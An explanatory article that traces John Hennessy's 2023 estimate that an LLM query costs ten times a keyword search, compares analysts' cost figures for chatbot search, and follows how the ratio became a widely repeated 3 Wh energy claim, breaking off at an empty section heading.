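# John Hennessy's 2023 estimate that a large language model query costs ten times a keyword search

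## What did Hennessy say, and what did the estimate compare?

In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, estimated that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on text, that answers by generating words one piece at a time. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. A keyword search looks up and ranks pages in an index that the search company has built beforehand. Hennessy was comparing costs in money, and commentators took his estimate as a measure of what chatbots would cost a search company. Later writers converted it into a widely repeated claim about electricity.

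The estimate appeared on 22 February 2023 in Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), an article by Jeffrey Dastin and Stephen Nellis on the expense of adding AI like ChatGPT to web search. Hennessy had better grounds than most company chairmen for such a guess, because he is a computer architect, and working out what a computation costs is a large part of computer architecture. He co-founded the chip company MIPS Computer Systems, was president of Stanford University from 2000 to 2016 and has chaired Alphabet since 2018. He also shared the 2017 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The citation, quoted in Software Engineering Daily's interview with him (2025), credits him with pioneering "a systematic, quantitative approach" to designing and evaluating computers. But a chairman does not run the company's data centres, and Reuters did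 not report that Hennessy had consulted the people who do.

### The paraphrase and the quotation

The figure of ten is not a direct quotation. In the reporters' paraphrase, an exchange with an LLM "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search", though fine-tuning would help reduce the expense quickly. The Japan Times ran the sentence with almost the same wording. Since "likely" belongs to the paraphrase too, a reader cannot tell whether Hennessy volunteered a hedged number, agreed to one that a reporter put to him, or gave a range that the reporters rounded. (Taken literally, "10 times more" would even mean eleven times as much, but nobody seems to have read it that way.)

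Further down, the article quotes Hennessy directly in two fragments, neither of which contains a ratio. "It's inference costs you have to drive down," he told Reuters, and he called this "a couple year problem at worst". Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, as opposed to training it. Hennessy was therefore referring to the expense that recurs with every answer, and he expected engineers to bring it down within about two years.

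### Why writing an answer costs more than looking one up

Most of the work in a keyword search is done before anyone types a query, when the search company's programs read the web and compile an index. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003), a paper by Google engineers, describes the remaining steps. One group of servers looks up each word of the query in an inverted index, which lists the documents containing that word. The servers intersect those lists to find the matching documents, then give each a relevance score that determines its place on the page. A second group of servers fetches the title and a short extract for each result, while other machines check the spelling and pick advertisements.

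Even in 2003, an average Google query read hundreds of megabytes of data and used tens of billions of processor cycles. The index divides easily into pieces, so Google could spread each query over many cheap PCs working in parallel.

An LLM has no finished answer to fetch. It has to compute one, and the computation involves the model's parameters, the numerical values that training has set. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, a paper by Google researchers from three months before the Reuters article, set out the arithmetic. The system first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a phase that engineers call prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the question at once. In the next phase, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Every token, read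 or written, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. For a model with N parameters this gives roughly

operations ≈ 2 × N × (tokens read + tokens written)

Reuters reported that the model OpenAI had updated to make ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters. At that size, each token takes about 350 billion operations, so a 50-token question and a 100-token answer would take a little over 50 trillion. A model twice as large would need twice as many operations.

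Fifty trillion operations seems to be a thousand or more times the tens of billions of cycles for a search in 2003, far above Hennessy's factor of ten, but the two counts do not convert into money at the same rate. Google Search had changed a great deal in twenty years, and companies run LLMs on chips that do this kind of arithmetic very cheaply. In slides hosted by Stanford University for a January 2026 talk, Hennessy listed the peak speed of TPU v4, one of Google's in-house AI chips, as 275 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would finish the whole exchange in about a fifth of a second.

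No chip achieves this in practice, because its computing circuits have to wait for data from memory. The parameters of a very large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so the operator has to divide them among many chips. Those chips must move the parameters from memory to their computing circuits again for each step of the answer. When only a few requests run together, this transfer takes longer than the arithmetic, and expensive circuits sit idle. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, still counted this among the main obstacles to cheap inference. An operator can lower the cost per token by batching many users' requests so that they share each transfer, but a service that promises very quick replies can batch fewer requests.

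Pope and colleagues reported that Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, could run on 64 TPU v4 chips and produce a quick reply. It took 1.9 seconds to process a 64-token message and 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation, then write a reply of 64 tokens, or about fifty words. Other requests can share the chips during that time, but this is still a lot of hardware for a short paragraph, so it is quite believable that a reply costs much more than an index lookup. Whether it costs three, ten or thirty times as much depends on details that Hennessy did not give or that Reuters did not print.

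### What the estimate leaves open

It is unclear which model Hennessy meant. Google had said that month that its chatbot, Bard, would run on a smaller version of its LaMDA model, which needed "significantly less computing power". Hennessy may have meant that version, the full-sized LaMDA, or the model behind ChatGPT. If cost were proportional to the number of parameters, a model a tenth of the size would eliminate the tenfold difference. The real relationship is less exact because of memory and batching, as explained above, but the choice of model could easily change the ratio by several times.

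"An exchange" is also vague, since it could mean one question with its reply or a whole conversation. The article doesn't make clear which, because Dastin and Nellis reported costs in three different units. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of cost per conversation, Hennessy spoke of an exchange, and the bank Morgan Stanley had estimated cost per search query. If the tenfold figure is right for one question with a 100-token answer, five such turns would cost as much as fifty searches, and probably somewhat more, since the model must also process the earlier turns each time. But a person might need several searches to learn what one conversation provides, and comparing one exchange with one search leaves this out.

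The ratio also depends on which expenses are counted. Barroso and colleagues counted only computing costs in Google's cost per query, which they defined as the depreciation of the machines plus the cost of hosting, administering and repairing them, divided by the machines' performance. A full accounting would add the company's other expenses, such as staff and the payments that make Google the default search engine on other companies' phones. Adding the same overhead to both sides brings the ratio closer to one, so an LLM answer could cost ten times as much as a search in computing and perhaps only two or three times as much with everything included. Hennessy's remark about driving down inference costs suggests that he meant computing costs, though Reuters did not quote him saying so.

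Computing cost is also different from energy use. In the 2003 paper's worked example, a rack of servers cost $7,700 a month in depreciation and $1,500 a month in power and cooling. Because most of the money went on buying machines, a ratio of costs can't simply be treated as a ratio of watt-hours. These are old figures for ordinary PCs, so they aren't a guide to the proportions for AI chips.

The phrase "standard keyword search" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a pure index lookup or Google Search as it ran in 2023, which also used neural networks. In 2019 Google began using BERT, a neural network that interprets the words of a query in relation to one another. Some BERT models were so demanding that Google used its TPU chips to serve search results for the first time, according to its *Understanding searches better than ever before*. By early 2022 BERT played a role in "almost every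 English query", according to Google's *How AI powers great search results*. BERT helps Search find and rank existing pages, which avoids the slow process of generating an answer token by token, but it still adds to the cost of a search. A ratio measured against Google Search as it ran in 2023 would therefore be lower than one measured against a pure index lookup.

Reuters gave no basis for the number and no dollar amount for either side of the comparison. Hennessy may have seen internal figures, or he may have reasoned from what an experienced computer architect knows about chips and models. Reuters also cited an unnamed source close to Google, who thought it too early to pin down what chatbots might cost because efficiency and usage varied widely with the technology and AI already powered products like search. That caution seems right, and it applies to Hennessy's figure too. His estimate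 is best read as an order of magnitude from someone well placed to judge one, rather than as a measurement, and the difference between ten and, say, six should not be given much weight.

### Bard, Bing and the TechSurge remarks

Hennessy gave the interview at an awkward time for Alphabet. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November, and Bove (2023) wrote in *A robot's $100 billion error* that its success gave the startup a head start. On 6 February, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) as an experimental service, open at first only to "trusted testers". Almost immediately afterwards, Microsoft held an event to present a new version of its search engine, Bing, with AI chat built in.

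Then Bard, in its own advertisement, wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Conversation pointed out that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger reported that its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, and also attributed the drop to a company event that had failed to impress.

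Five days later, on 13 February, Hennessy spoke at TechSurge, a conference that the venture capital firm Celesta Capital held in Mountain View, California. Asked about Google's slowness, he said the company had been "hesitant to productize this" because it did not think the technology was ready, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2023) carried. He thought generative AI was still one to two years from being truly useful to the broader public. SiliconANGLE's *'Salad shooter'* (2023), a report from the same event, quotes him warning against releasing a system that "says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things". He also said ChatGPT's main flaw was that it is confident even when it is wrong. The reporter added that people at Google had an obvious motive for doubting a rival's product, but that Hennessy's record made his doubts hard to dismiss.

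In the same conversation, Hennessy described cost as a problem to fix before the technology could be practical. He said that the industry would have to "tame the cost of these things", according to the partial transcript that the organiser published in *Tech Trend Outlook* (DeWitt, 2023). He proposed models "more fine tuned for particular tasks" in place of one system that does everything.

This passage helps clarify what "fine-tuning" means in the Reuters paraphrase. In machine learning, fine-tuning usually means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. That alone doesn't make the model cheaper to run, because the number of parameters and the arithmetic for each token stay the same. It can save money if it lets a company use a much smaller model for a narrow job. Hennessy probably meant this, although the everyday sense of "fine-tuning" as making small improvements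 would also fit the Reuters sentence.

Hennessy has since argued for smaller models. In the 2025 interview with Software Engineering Daily, he said that a model with one billion parameters could do pretty well in many applications compared with one that has 500 billion. By the formula above, the smaller model would need one five-hundredth of the arithmetic per token. One of his 2026 slides, headed "Small is Beautiful", compares a model with 14 billion parameters to one with 32 billion. The smaller model reached 98% of the larger one's accuracy using a fifth of the energy.

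Paul Daugherty, then chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, told Reuters that accuracy and the cost of running a chatbot at scale were the two main reasons companies with billions of users had not rolled one out overnight. Hennessy raised both problems in public that month, but he attributed Google's own hesitation to wrong and toxic answers.

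## What would a tenfold cost have meant for a search company?

Google offers search for free and earns its money from advertisers, who typically pay only when someone clicks through to their website. A click on an advertisement for ski boots brings in the same amount however much computing the results page took. If every answer cost ten times as much to produce, Google would have no search fee to raise, and the extra cost would come out of its profit.

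In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, written for the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated that profit at about half a cent per Google search. They divided Google's 2022 search revenue of $162.45 billion by 320,000 searches a second and got 1.61 cents per search. They then used the operating margin of Google's services division to work out a full cost of 1.06 cents, which covers staff, web crawling and payments to Apple as well as computing. If an LLM added more than half a cent to the cost of every search, Google would lose money on search.

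The average also covers searches that earn very different amounts. Google has said that 80% of its searches show no advertisements at the top of the results. The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?*, from February 2023, pointed out that many of these are probably requests for information, such as the capital of Spain. Chatbots are most useful for such questions, which interest advertisers least.

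Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, encouraged the worry when he presented the new Bing that month. He predicted that the gross margin of search, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing it, would "drop forever", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google’s search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023).

### Morgan Stanley's $6 billion

On 10 January, six weeks before Hennessy's interview appeared, Boughedda (2023) reported in *Alphabet's Google margins could be at risk from ChatGPT* that Morgan Stanley analysts estimated a ChatGPT query cost seven times as much as a paid search. Their estimate for a ChatGPT query averaged 2 cents, within a range of 0.4 to 4.4 cents. They expected Alphabet's operating margin to fall by about 1.5 percentage points if AI replaced one Google search in ten by 2025. This generously assumed that AI answers would earn as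 much as ordinary searches.

By 9 February the analysts had lowered their estimate of the extra computing cost to Google to between 0.22 and 2.2 cents per query, about half the January figures (Boughedda, 2023). They had started from the price Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, charged to rent Nvidia's A100 chips, and assumed that half of it was Azure's gross margin. That assumption probably explains the halving, since Google runs its own machines and would not pay that margin. The analysts now thought that natural-language queries might be five times as expensive on average, and that every 10% of searches with an AI answer would add $1.2 billion to Google's expenses in 2024.

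Reuters used this version. Morgan Stanley put the cost of Google's 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each, and projected $6 billion of extra expense by 2024 if an LLM answered half of them in 50 words. Half of 3.3 trillion is 1.65 trillion, so the projection implies about 0.36 cents extra per AI answer. With the fifth of a cent for the search underneath, the total comes to 0.56 cents, or 2.8 times the cost of an ordinary search. (This holds the number of searches constant. If searches grew by 2024, the implied ratio would be lower still.)

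So the $6 billion figure is based on a much smaller ratio than the bank's average of five, apparently because 50 words is a short answer. The Economist reported an estimate from Brian Nowak, a Morgan Stanley analyst, that ranged from $700 million to $11.6 billion for every 10% of searches that moved to AI by 2025, depending on the average length of a reply.

### Hennessy's ratio in dollars

Reuters printed Hennessy's tenfold figure two paragraphs above the $6 billion, and a reader could easily take the one for the price of the other. Applying his ratio to Morgan Stanley's cost per search gives a far larger bill:

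10 × 0.2 cents = 2 cents per LLM answer

(2 − 0.2) cents × 1.65 trillion answers ≈ $30 billion a year

That is five times Morgan Stanley's projection and about half of Alphabet's 2022 net income of nearly $60 billion. If Google had answered every search this way, the extra cost would have roughly equalled all of that income.

Two cents is also close to the figure OpenAI's Sam Altman had given publicly. He wrote on Twitter on 5 December 2022 that "the compute costs are eye-watering" (Fortune, 2023), and Reuters gave his figure as a couple of cents or more per conversation. This is weak support for Hennessy's per-query estimate, because a conversation usually contains several replies. If a two-cent conversation contains six, each reply costs a third of a cent, and a single question costs less than twice as much as a keyword search.

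People lost track of this difference almost at once. On an investor call on 7 February, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said Altman had spoken of "a couple of cents per query" and related this to 10 billion searches a day across the market, according to the transcript of Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Those searches would cost $73 billion a year at 2 cents each, but about $12 billion at a third of a cent.

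### SemiAnalysis's $36 billion and $3 billion

Patel and Ahmad based their estimate on the hardware ChatGPT would need. They assumed that it had 13 million daily users, each receiving 15 replies, and that serving them took nearly 29,000 A100 chips at $1 an hour. This comes to $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents of computing per reply. They also assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, replies averaging 2,000 tokens and chips that sat idle half the time, and they invited readers to challenge any of these assumptions. Fortune reported in January that Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had put ChatGPT's running cost at $100,000 a day, about a seventh of their figure.

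Patel and Ahmad multiplied 0.36 cents by the number of Google searches in the year and got $36 billion. That would have cut the operating income of Google's services division from $55.5 billion to $19.5 billion. The servers and networking alone would have cost more than $100 billion. Patel and Ahmad did not expect this to happen, and called it a "fun thought experiment" that assumed no improvement in software or hardware.

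Four days later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) lowered the estimated cost to $3 billion in *Peeling The Onion’s Layers* by making three changes. They counted the tokens in 84 real answers from the new Bing and found about 350 in each, rather than 2,000. If cost is proportional to length, this reduces $36 billion to $6.3 billion. They then supposed that a fifth of searches would not need an LLM, which leaves about $5 billion. Finally, they replaced Nvidia's chips with Google's own TPUs, which would have to save roughly another 40% to reach $3 billion.

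The $3 billion, spread over the remaining searches, is less than 0.04 cents per answer. Google would still have had to spend about $20 billion upfront on hardware and data centres.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap in the totals comes from the number of searches. Patel and Ahmad's rate of 320,000 a second, which they attributed to unnamed sources, would come to about 10 trillion a year, three times Morgan Stanley's count. It looks too high. The Economist's 100,000 a second comes to about 3.2 trillion a year, and the 10 billion a day that Weiss mentioned comes to 3.65 trillion for all search engines. In early 2025, Google claimed only "more than 5 trillion" a year, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025).

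With 3.3 trillion searches, the $36 billion falls to $12 billion. Each search also looks more valuable, because the same revenue works out at 4.9 cents per search, with a full cost of 3.2 cents and a profit of 1.7 cents. Hennessy's ratio would have added 1.8 cents to the cost of each search. On these rough numbers, a tenfold computing cost on every search would have been just enough to wipe out the average profit.

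The analysts also differed over the cost of a search. Morgan Stanley put it at a fifth of a cent and SemiAnalysis at 1.06 cents, so SemiAnalysis's 0.36 cents for a ChatGPT reply is 1.8 times the first figure but only a third of the second. Morgan Stanley's fifth of a cent can't include all of Google's expenses. Over 3.3 trillion searches it adds up to $6.6 billion, less than half of the roughly $15 billion a year that, according to The Economist, Google paid Apple to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Morgan Stanley's figure must be close to the cost of computing alone, whereas SemiAnalysis's includes all expenses.

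Analysts at the bank UBS estimated a range that included both Morgan Stanley's ratios and Hennessy's. MediaPost's *UBS Analysts Estimate Costs Of Google Bard On Search Queries* put the analysts' base estimate at about 0.3 cents per search, plus another 0.3 to 2.8 cents when Bard also answered. The analysts expected Bard to answer 10% to 20% of searches, at a total cost of $1.2 billion to $12.6 billion in 2023.

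| Estimate (early 2023) | Ordinary search | LLM answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, January | about 0.29 cents | 2 cents | 7 |
| Morgan Stanley, February, 50-word answers | 0.2 cents | 0.56 cents, including the search | 2.8 |
| UBS | 0.3 cents | 0.6 to 3.1 cents, including the search | 2 to 10 |
| SemiAnalysis | 1.06 cents, all expenses | 0.36 cents, computing only | 0.34 |

Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis both estimate about 0.36 cents of extra computing per answer, but the match is a coincidence. Morgan Stanley assumes an answer of 50 words, or about 65 tokens, while SemiAnalysis assumes 2,000 tokens, so its estimated cost per token is about one-thirtieth of Morgan Stanley's. Because estimates of the basic cost of LLMs differ so much, none of these ratios can confirm or refute Hennessy's, although his ratio of ten is at the high end.

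### How the industry replied

Microsoft answered that the cost mattered far more to Google. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told Weiss on the February call that each new user or additional search would bring "incremental gross margin dollars for us", even at the higher cost of serving it. Her colleague Phil Ockenden valued each percentage point of the search advertising market at $2 billion in revenue. He also expected users to see fewer advertisements, but advertisers to pay more for each one.

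By SemiAnalysis's figures, an LLM answer adds 0.36 cents of cost to a search that Google already handles, and perhaps no revenue. If Bing wins that search from Google, Microsoft gains 1.61 cents of revenue and can easily afford the extra 0.36. Microsoft would also pay more for the searches Bing already had, but those were only about 3% of the world's searches. Google had 93% and, in Nadella's words, had to "defend it all".

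The argument depends on users switching, and at first they didn't. In July, Kahn (2023) reported in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* that Bing's share was essentially unchanged at 2.8%, while Google's had risen slightly.

Richard Socher, who ran the small search engine You.com, told Reuters that adding AI chat, charts, videos and other generative tools had raised expenses by 30% to 50%. That may be consistent with Hennessy's tenfold estimate, because Socher seems to have meant the company's total expenses. If ordinary searches had accounted for 5% of You.com's spending, making each one ten times as expensive would have raised the total by 45%.

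Google could cut the cost most directly by using a smaller model. Patel and Ahmad thought it had no choice but to launch Bard on the light version of LaMDA, since a full-sized model would have reduced its margins too much. UBS also found that model size affected the cost more than anything else. Even its most expensive case, at an extra 2.8 cents per answer, assumed a model less than half the size of the full LaMDA.

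But small models may give worse answers. Goldstein told The Washington Post in *AI chatbots lose money every time you use them* (2023) that the models then in use "are really not the best models available", and that companies might have avoided some of their falsehoods and biased results if cost had not been a concern. *The High Cost of Serving LLMs*, a commentary on that article, found the expense modest for software developers. It estimated that generating enough text for an hour of reading cost about 8 cents. A developer can pass that cost on to a customer, but a free search engine has to recover it from advertising.

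The obvious alternative was to charge users. OpenAI had begun selling a better ChatGPT service for $20 a month, which would cover the computing for a thousand conversations at 2 cents each. Charging was less attractive for Google. Kahn cited a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in which 93% of people said they would not pay more than $10 a month for a chatbot. In 2022, Google earned $224 billion from advertising and $29 billion from its other products, excluding cloud computing and experimental ventures.

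Google could also answer many searches without an LLM. Someone who types "Wikipedia" into the search box wants a link, and an LLM would only add cost. Patel and Ahmad allowed for this when they excluded a fifth of searches. But The Economist counted these navigational searches, along with shopping queries, among those that chatbots would have to handle to make much money. Excluding them lowers costs but leaves the LLM with the searches that earn the least.

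### How commentators read the ratio

The trade press quickly turned Hennessy's comparison into a forecast for Google's search business. 9to5Google's *Google’s Bard AI could cost 10x as much as traditional keyword search* applied it to Bard, although Reuters had not reported which model he had in mind. An Ars Technica story went further, with a headline that Slashdot repeated in *ChatGPT-Style Search Represents a 10x Cost Increase For Google, Microsoft*. Such an increase would have required each company to use an LLM for every search, and even then only its computing costs would have risen tenfold.

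After OpenAI reported large savings in March 2023, MediaPost wrote that Hennessy had sparked the "initial fears of high costs". This overstates his role, since Morgan Stanley's warning came first and the SemiAnalysis estimates were already in circulation. The article treated his figure as a financial cost and set it beside UBS's costs per query. But it opened by saying that little had been written about the environmental impact of a search, and gave Hennessy's ratio of dollar costs directly afterwards.

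## How did a remark about cost become a claim about electricity?

MediaPost placed Hennessy's ratio beside a comment about the environment but did not turn it into units of energy. Alex de Vries did that in October 2023. De Vries was a PhD candidate at VU Amsterdam and had founded Digiconomist, a company that researches the unintended consequences of digital trends. In a commentary for the journal *Joule*, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), he quoted the Reuters sentence, took 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) as the electricity for a standard Google search, and multiplied:

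0.3 Wh × 10 = 3 Wh per LLM interaction

A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so 3 Wh would keep a 10-watt bulb lit for 18 minutes. De Vries wrote only that the remark "suggests" this consumption. The multiplication is valid only if an answer that costs ten times as much also uses ten times as much electricity.

### Google's figure from 2009

The 0.3 Wh figure was already 14 years old. It comes from a blog post, *Powering a Google search*, that Google (2009) published after the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross calculated that a typical search produces 7 grams of carbon dioxide. Urs Hölzle, Google's senior vice president of operations, replied that this was many times too high, because each server handling a query works on it for only a few thousandths of a second. He added earlier work such as building the index and arrived at "0.0003 kWh of energy per search, or 1 kJ",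 according to eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims*.

In *Leo Hickman on the carbon cost of Googling* (Willison, 2009), the programmer Simon Willison suspected that Wissner-Gross had divided all of Google's emissions, including those from spare capacity, by the number of searches, while Google had counted only the servers processing the query. Spare machines use electricity too, so 0.3 Wh may have been low even in 2009.

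### The server count

De Vries then compared his 3 Wh with a second estimate, which he built from SemiAnalysis's model of the hardware behind ChatGPT. The model had 3,617 servers, each holding eight of Nvidia's A100 chips and drawing up to 6.5 kilowatts:

3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564 MWh a day

564 MWh ÷ 195 million requests ≈ 2.9 Wh per request

This calculation uses neither Hennessy's remark nor Google's 2009 figure, so it looks like independent confirmation. However, it assumes that every server runs at full power day and night. De Vries accordingly wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh, and SemiAnalysis itself had assumed that the chips sat idle half the time. (In the other direction, the 6.5 kilowatts leaves out cooling.)

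The length of the replies matters more. SemiAnalysis first assumed replies of 2,000 tokens but later counted about 350. If energy is proportional to length, the later count reduces the estimate from 2.9 Wh to about 0.5 Wh, so the close match between 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh was probably luck. SemiAnalysis made that correction eight months before the commentary appeared.

De Vries also calculated a higher figure of 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per request if Google used something like ChatGPT for every search. The upper end comes from dividing the electricity of 512,821 servers by 9 billion searches a day. But SemiAnalysis had sized that fleet for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day, which gives 2.9 Wh again. De Vries's remaining comparison was with BLOOM, an open model about the size of the one behind ChatGPT, which used 3.96 Wh per request in a research deployment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks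 AI trends, later pointed out that this deployment handled few requests and did not batch them, whereas any commercial service would.

The commentary was more careful than later uses of it suggest. De Vries calculated that answering every search with AI could use as much electricity as Ireland, but he thought this unlikely to happen soon, since Nvidia could not make the servers fast enough and they would cost Google too much. He warned against both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic expectations.

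### The International Energy Agency and the press

The claim gained authority when the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes widely used energy statistics, included it in *Electricity 2024*. The agency put a typical Google search at 0.3 Wh and a ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh, according to S&P Global. It calculated that 9 billion searches a day at the higher figure would take "almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year". A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours.

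All three inputs appear in de Vries's commentary. The IEA used 2.9 Wh rather than 3, so its figure apparently comes from the server count rather than from Hennessy, though the IEA left out the words "at most". The calculation also assumes that people would make each ChatGPT request in addition to an ordinary search. If the requests replaced searches, each would add 2.6 Wh, or about 8.5 TWh a year in total.

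Journalists then credited the comparison to whichever institution they got it from. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) attributed "up to 10 times as much energy" to the bank Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American nonprofit. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) attributed it to the IEA. Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, credited the Electric Power Research Institute with the figures of 2.9 and 0.3 Wh, then cited the IEA's figure of nearly 10 TWh.

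The three articles' figures for the energy of a ChatGPT request match to the decimal place, which suggests that they came from one source. Someone who read all three could easily mistake them for separate measurements by a bank, a research institute and an international agency.

### Why a cost ratio is not an energy ratio

If an LLM service and a search engine pay the same price for electricity, the two ratios are related as follows:

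energy ratio = cost ratio × (electricity's share of the LLM's cost ÷ electricity's share of the search's cost)

The ratio of the two costs equals the ratio of electricity used only when electricity makes up the same share of both costs. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 3 Wh costs 0.024 cents. This is about 7% of SemiAnalysis's figure of 0.36 cents for a ChatGPT reply, most of which pays for hardware. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that 7% to only 13%.

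At the 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh, the electricity for a search would cost 0.0024 cents, about 1% of Morgan Stanley's estimate of a fifth of a cent per search. On these numbers, an LLM reply uses ten times as much electricity as a search but costs only 1.8 times as much.

In Google's 2003 server rack, however, power and cooling made up 16% of the combined cost of depreciation and electricity. If that share still held for search servers in 2023, and electricity was 7% of the cost of an LLM reply, then a reply that cost ten times as much as a search would use only about four times as much energy.

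Neither result deserves much trust, because the inputs come from different analysts and from years far apart. De Vries's step had some basis, since cost and electricity use both rise with the number of chips at work and how long they run. A large gap in one therefore makes a large gap in the other likely. But Hennessy's remark doesn't show that the energy gap was tenfold rather than fourfold or twentyfold.

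### How far the claim spread

In *Misinformation by Omission* (June 2025), four researchers led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face traced the claim back through de Vries to the Reuters article and Google's blog post. They also examined 100 news articles, all published by 11 April 2025, that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53% gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison with a Google search. Another 22% gave other precise numbers for ChatGPT queries, which the researchers thought probably came from the same 3 Wh. Only 5% explicitly called for transparency or caution. A search for those words will favour articles that contain a number, so the percentages describe what a curious reader would have found rather than coverage of AI in general.

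Luccioni and colleagues considered the claim misleading partly because Hennessy had no relation to OpenAI, or to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, and so relied on second-hand information. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites him on ChatGPT. It is less fair to Hennessy, because Reuters reported a comparison between LLMs in general and keyword search. He chaired the company that runs the world's largest search engine and had built LLMs of its own, so he was better placed than almost any outsider to know about both. (The researchers also presented the Reuters paraphrase as his own words.)

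Their other objection, the age of the search figure, is stronger. Google's number was 16 years old by then, and search engines had since adopted neural networks of the same family as LLMs. The ratio's denominator is therefore unreliable, but it could be too high or too low, because neural networks add to the energy of a search while newer chips and better data centres reduce it.

Neither objection addresses the conversion of money into electricity. Their account of the claim's origin also omits the server count, which was the source of the 2.9 Wh figure in so many articles. Even if Hennessy had never spoken to Reuters, de Vries could have divided 2.9 by 0.3 and got a ratio of almost ten.

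### Later estimates for an ordinary answer

In February 2025, Epoch AI repeated the calculation for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not disclosed its size, so Epoch AI assumed that 100 billion parameters take part in producing each token and that an answer has 500 tokens:

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations

Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, can perform about 989 trillion such operations a second. Epoch AI assumed that it achieves a tenth of this in practice, so the answer occupies one chip for about a second. With its share of the server and the data centre, the chip can draw 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of that:

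1,500 watts × 0.7 × 1 second = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh

Epoch AI's estimate is a tenth of de Vries's. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to the token count, since the older estimate assumed 2,000 tokens of output and 4,000 of input. The rest comes from the newer chip, fewer active parameters and the allowance for servers running below full power.

Two companies published figures that summer. Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh in a parenthesis of his June blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't explain what he counted as a query or whether the figure was a measurement. In August, Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a median of 0.24 Wh for a text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors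 and memory around them used 0.06 Wh, and idle spare machines and data-centre overhead used about 0.02 Wh each. A narrower method of counting gave 0.10 Wh.

Researchers at Microsoft simulated thousands of queries on large models in busy data centres. Their paper, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), compares the result with earlier estimates, including one from May 2025 that Jegham and colleagues based on how fast GPT-4o returned text to users.

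| Estimate | Wh per query | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| de Vries, from Hennessy's ratio | about 3 | any LLM interaction, early 2023 |
| de Vries, from the server count | at most 2.9 | ChatGPT in early 2023, servers at full power, no cooling |
| Epoch AI | about 0.3 | GPT-4o, 500-token answer, modelled |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 | GPT-4o, 300-token answer, modelled |
| Altman | 0.34 | average ChatGPT query, no method given |
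| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | median Gemini text prompt, measured |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | median for models above 200 billion parameters, modelled |

In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (October 2026) found that the five lower figures agree within a factor of 1.8. De Vries's was the highest of the 33 estimates for a short chat answer. The agreement among the lower figures is reassuring because Epoch AI reached much the same answer without data from Google, OpenAI or Microsoft, which all have a motive to publish low numbers. Still, only Google's figure was measured on a commercial service, and the modelled estimates share some assumptions, such as servers running at about 70% of full power.

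The lower figures do not prove that 3 Wh was wrong for early 2023. As Bahi notes, Google reported that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Multiplying the May 2025 figure of 0.24 Wh by 33 gives nearly 8 Wh for May 2024, well above de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT a year earlier. The two services ran different models, so this doesn't show how much energy ChatGPT used. But 3 Wh may have been reasonable for some chatbots when de Vries published it, and it became misleading as people kept repeating it in 2025.

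### Reasoning answers and agents

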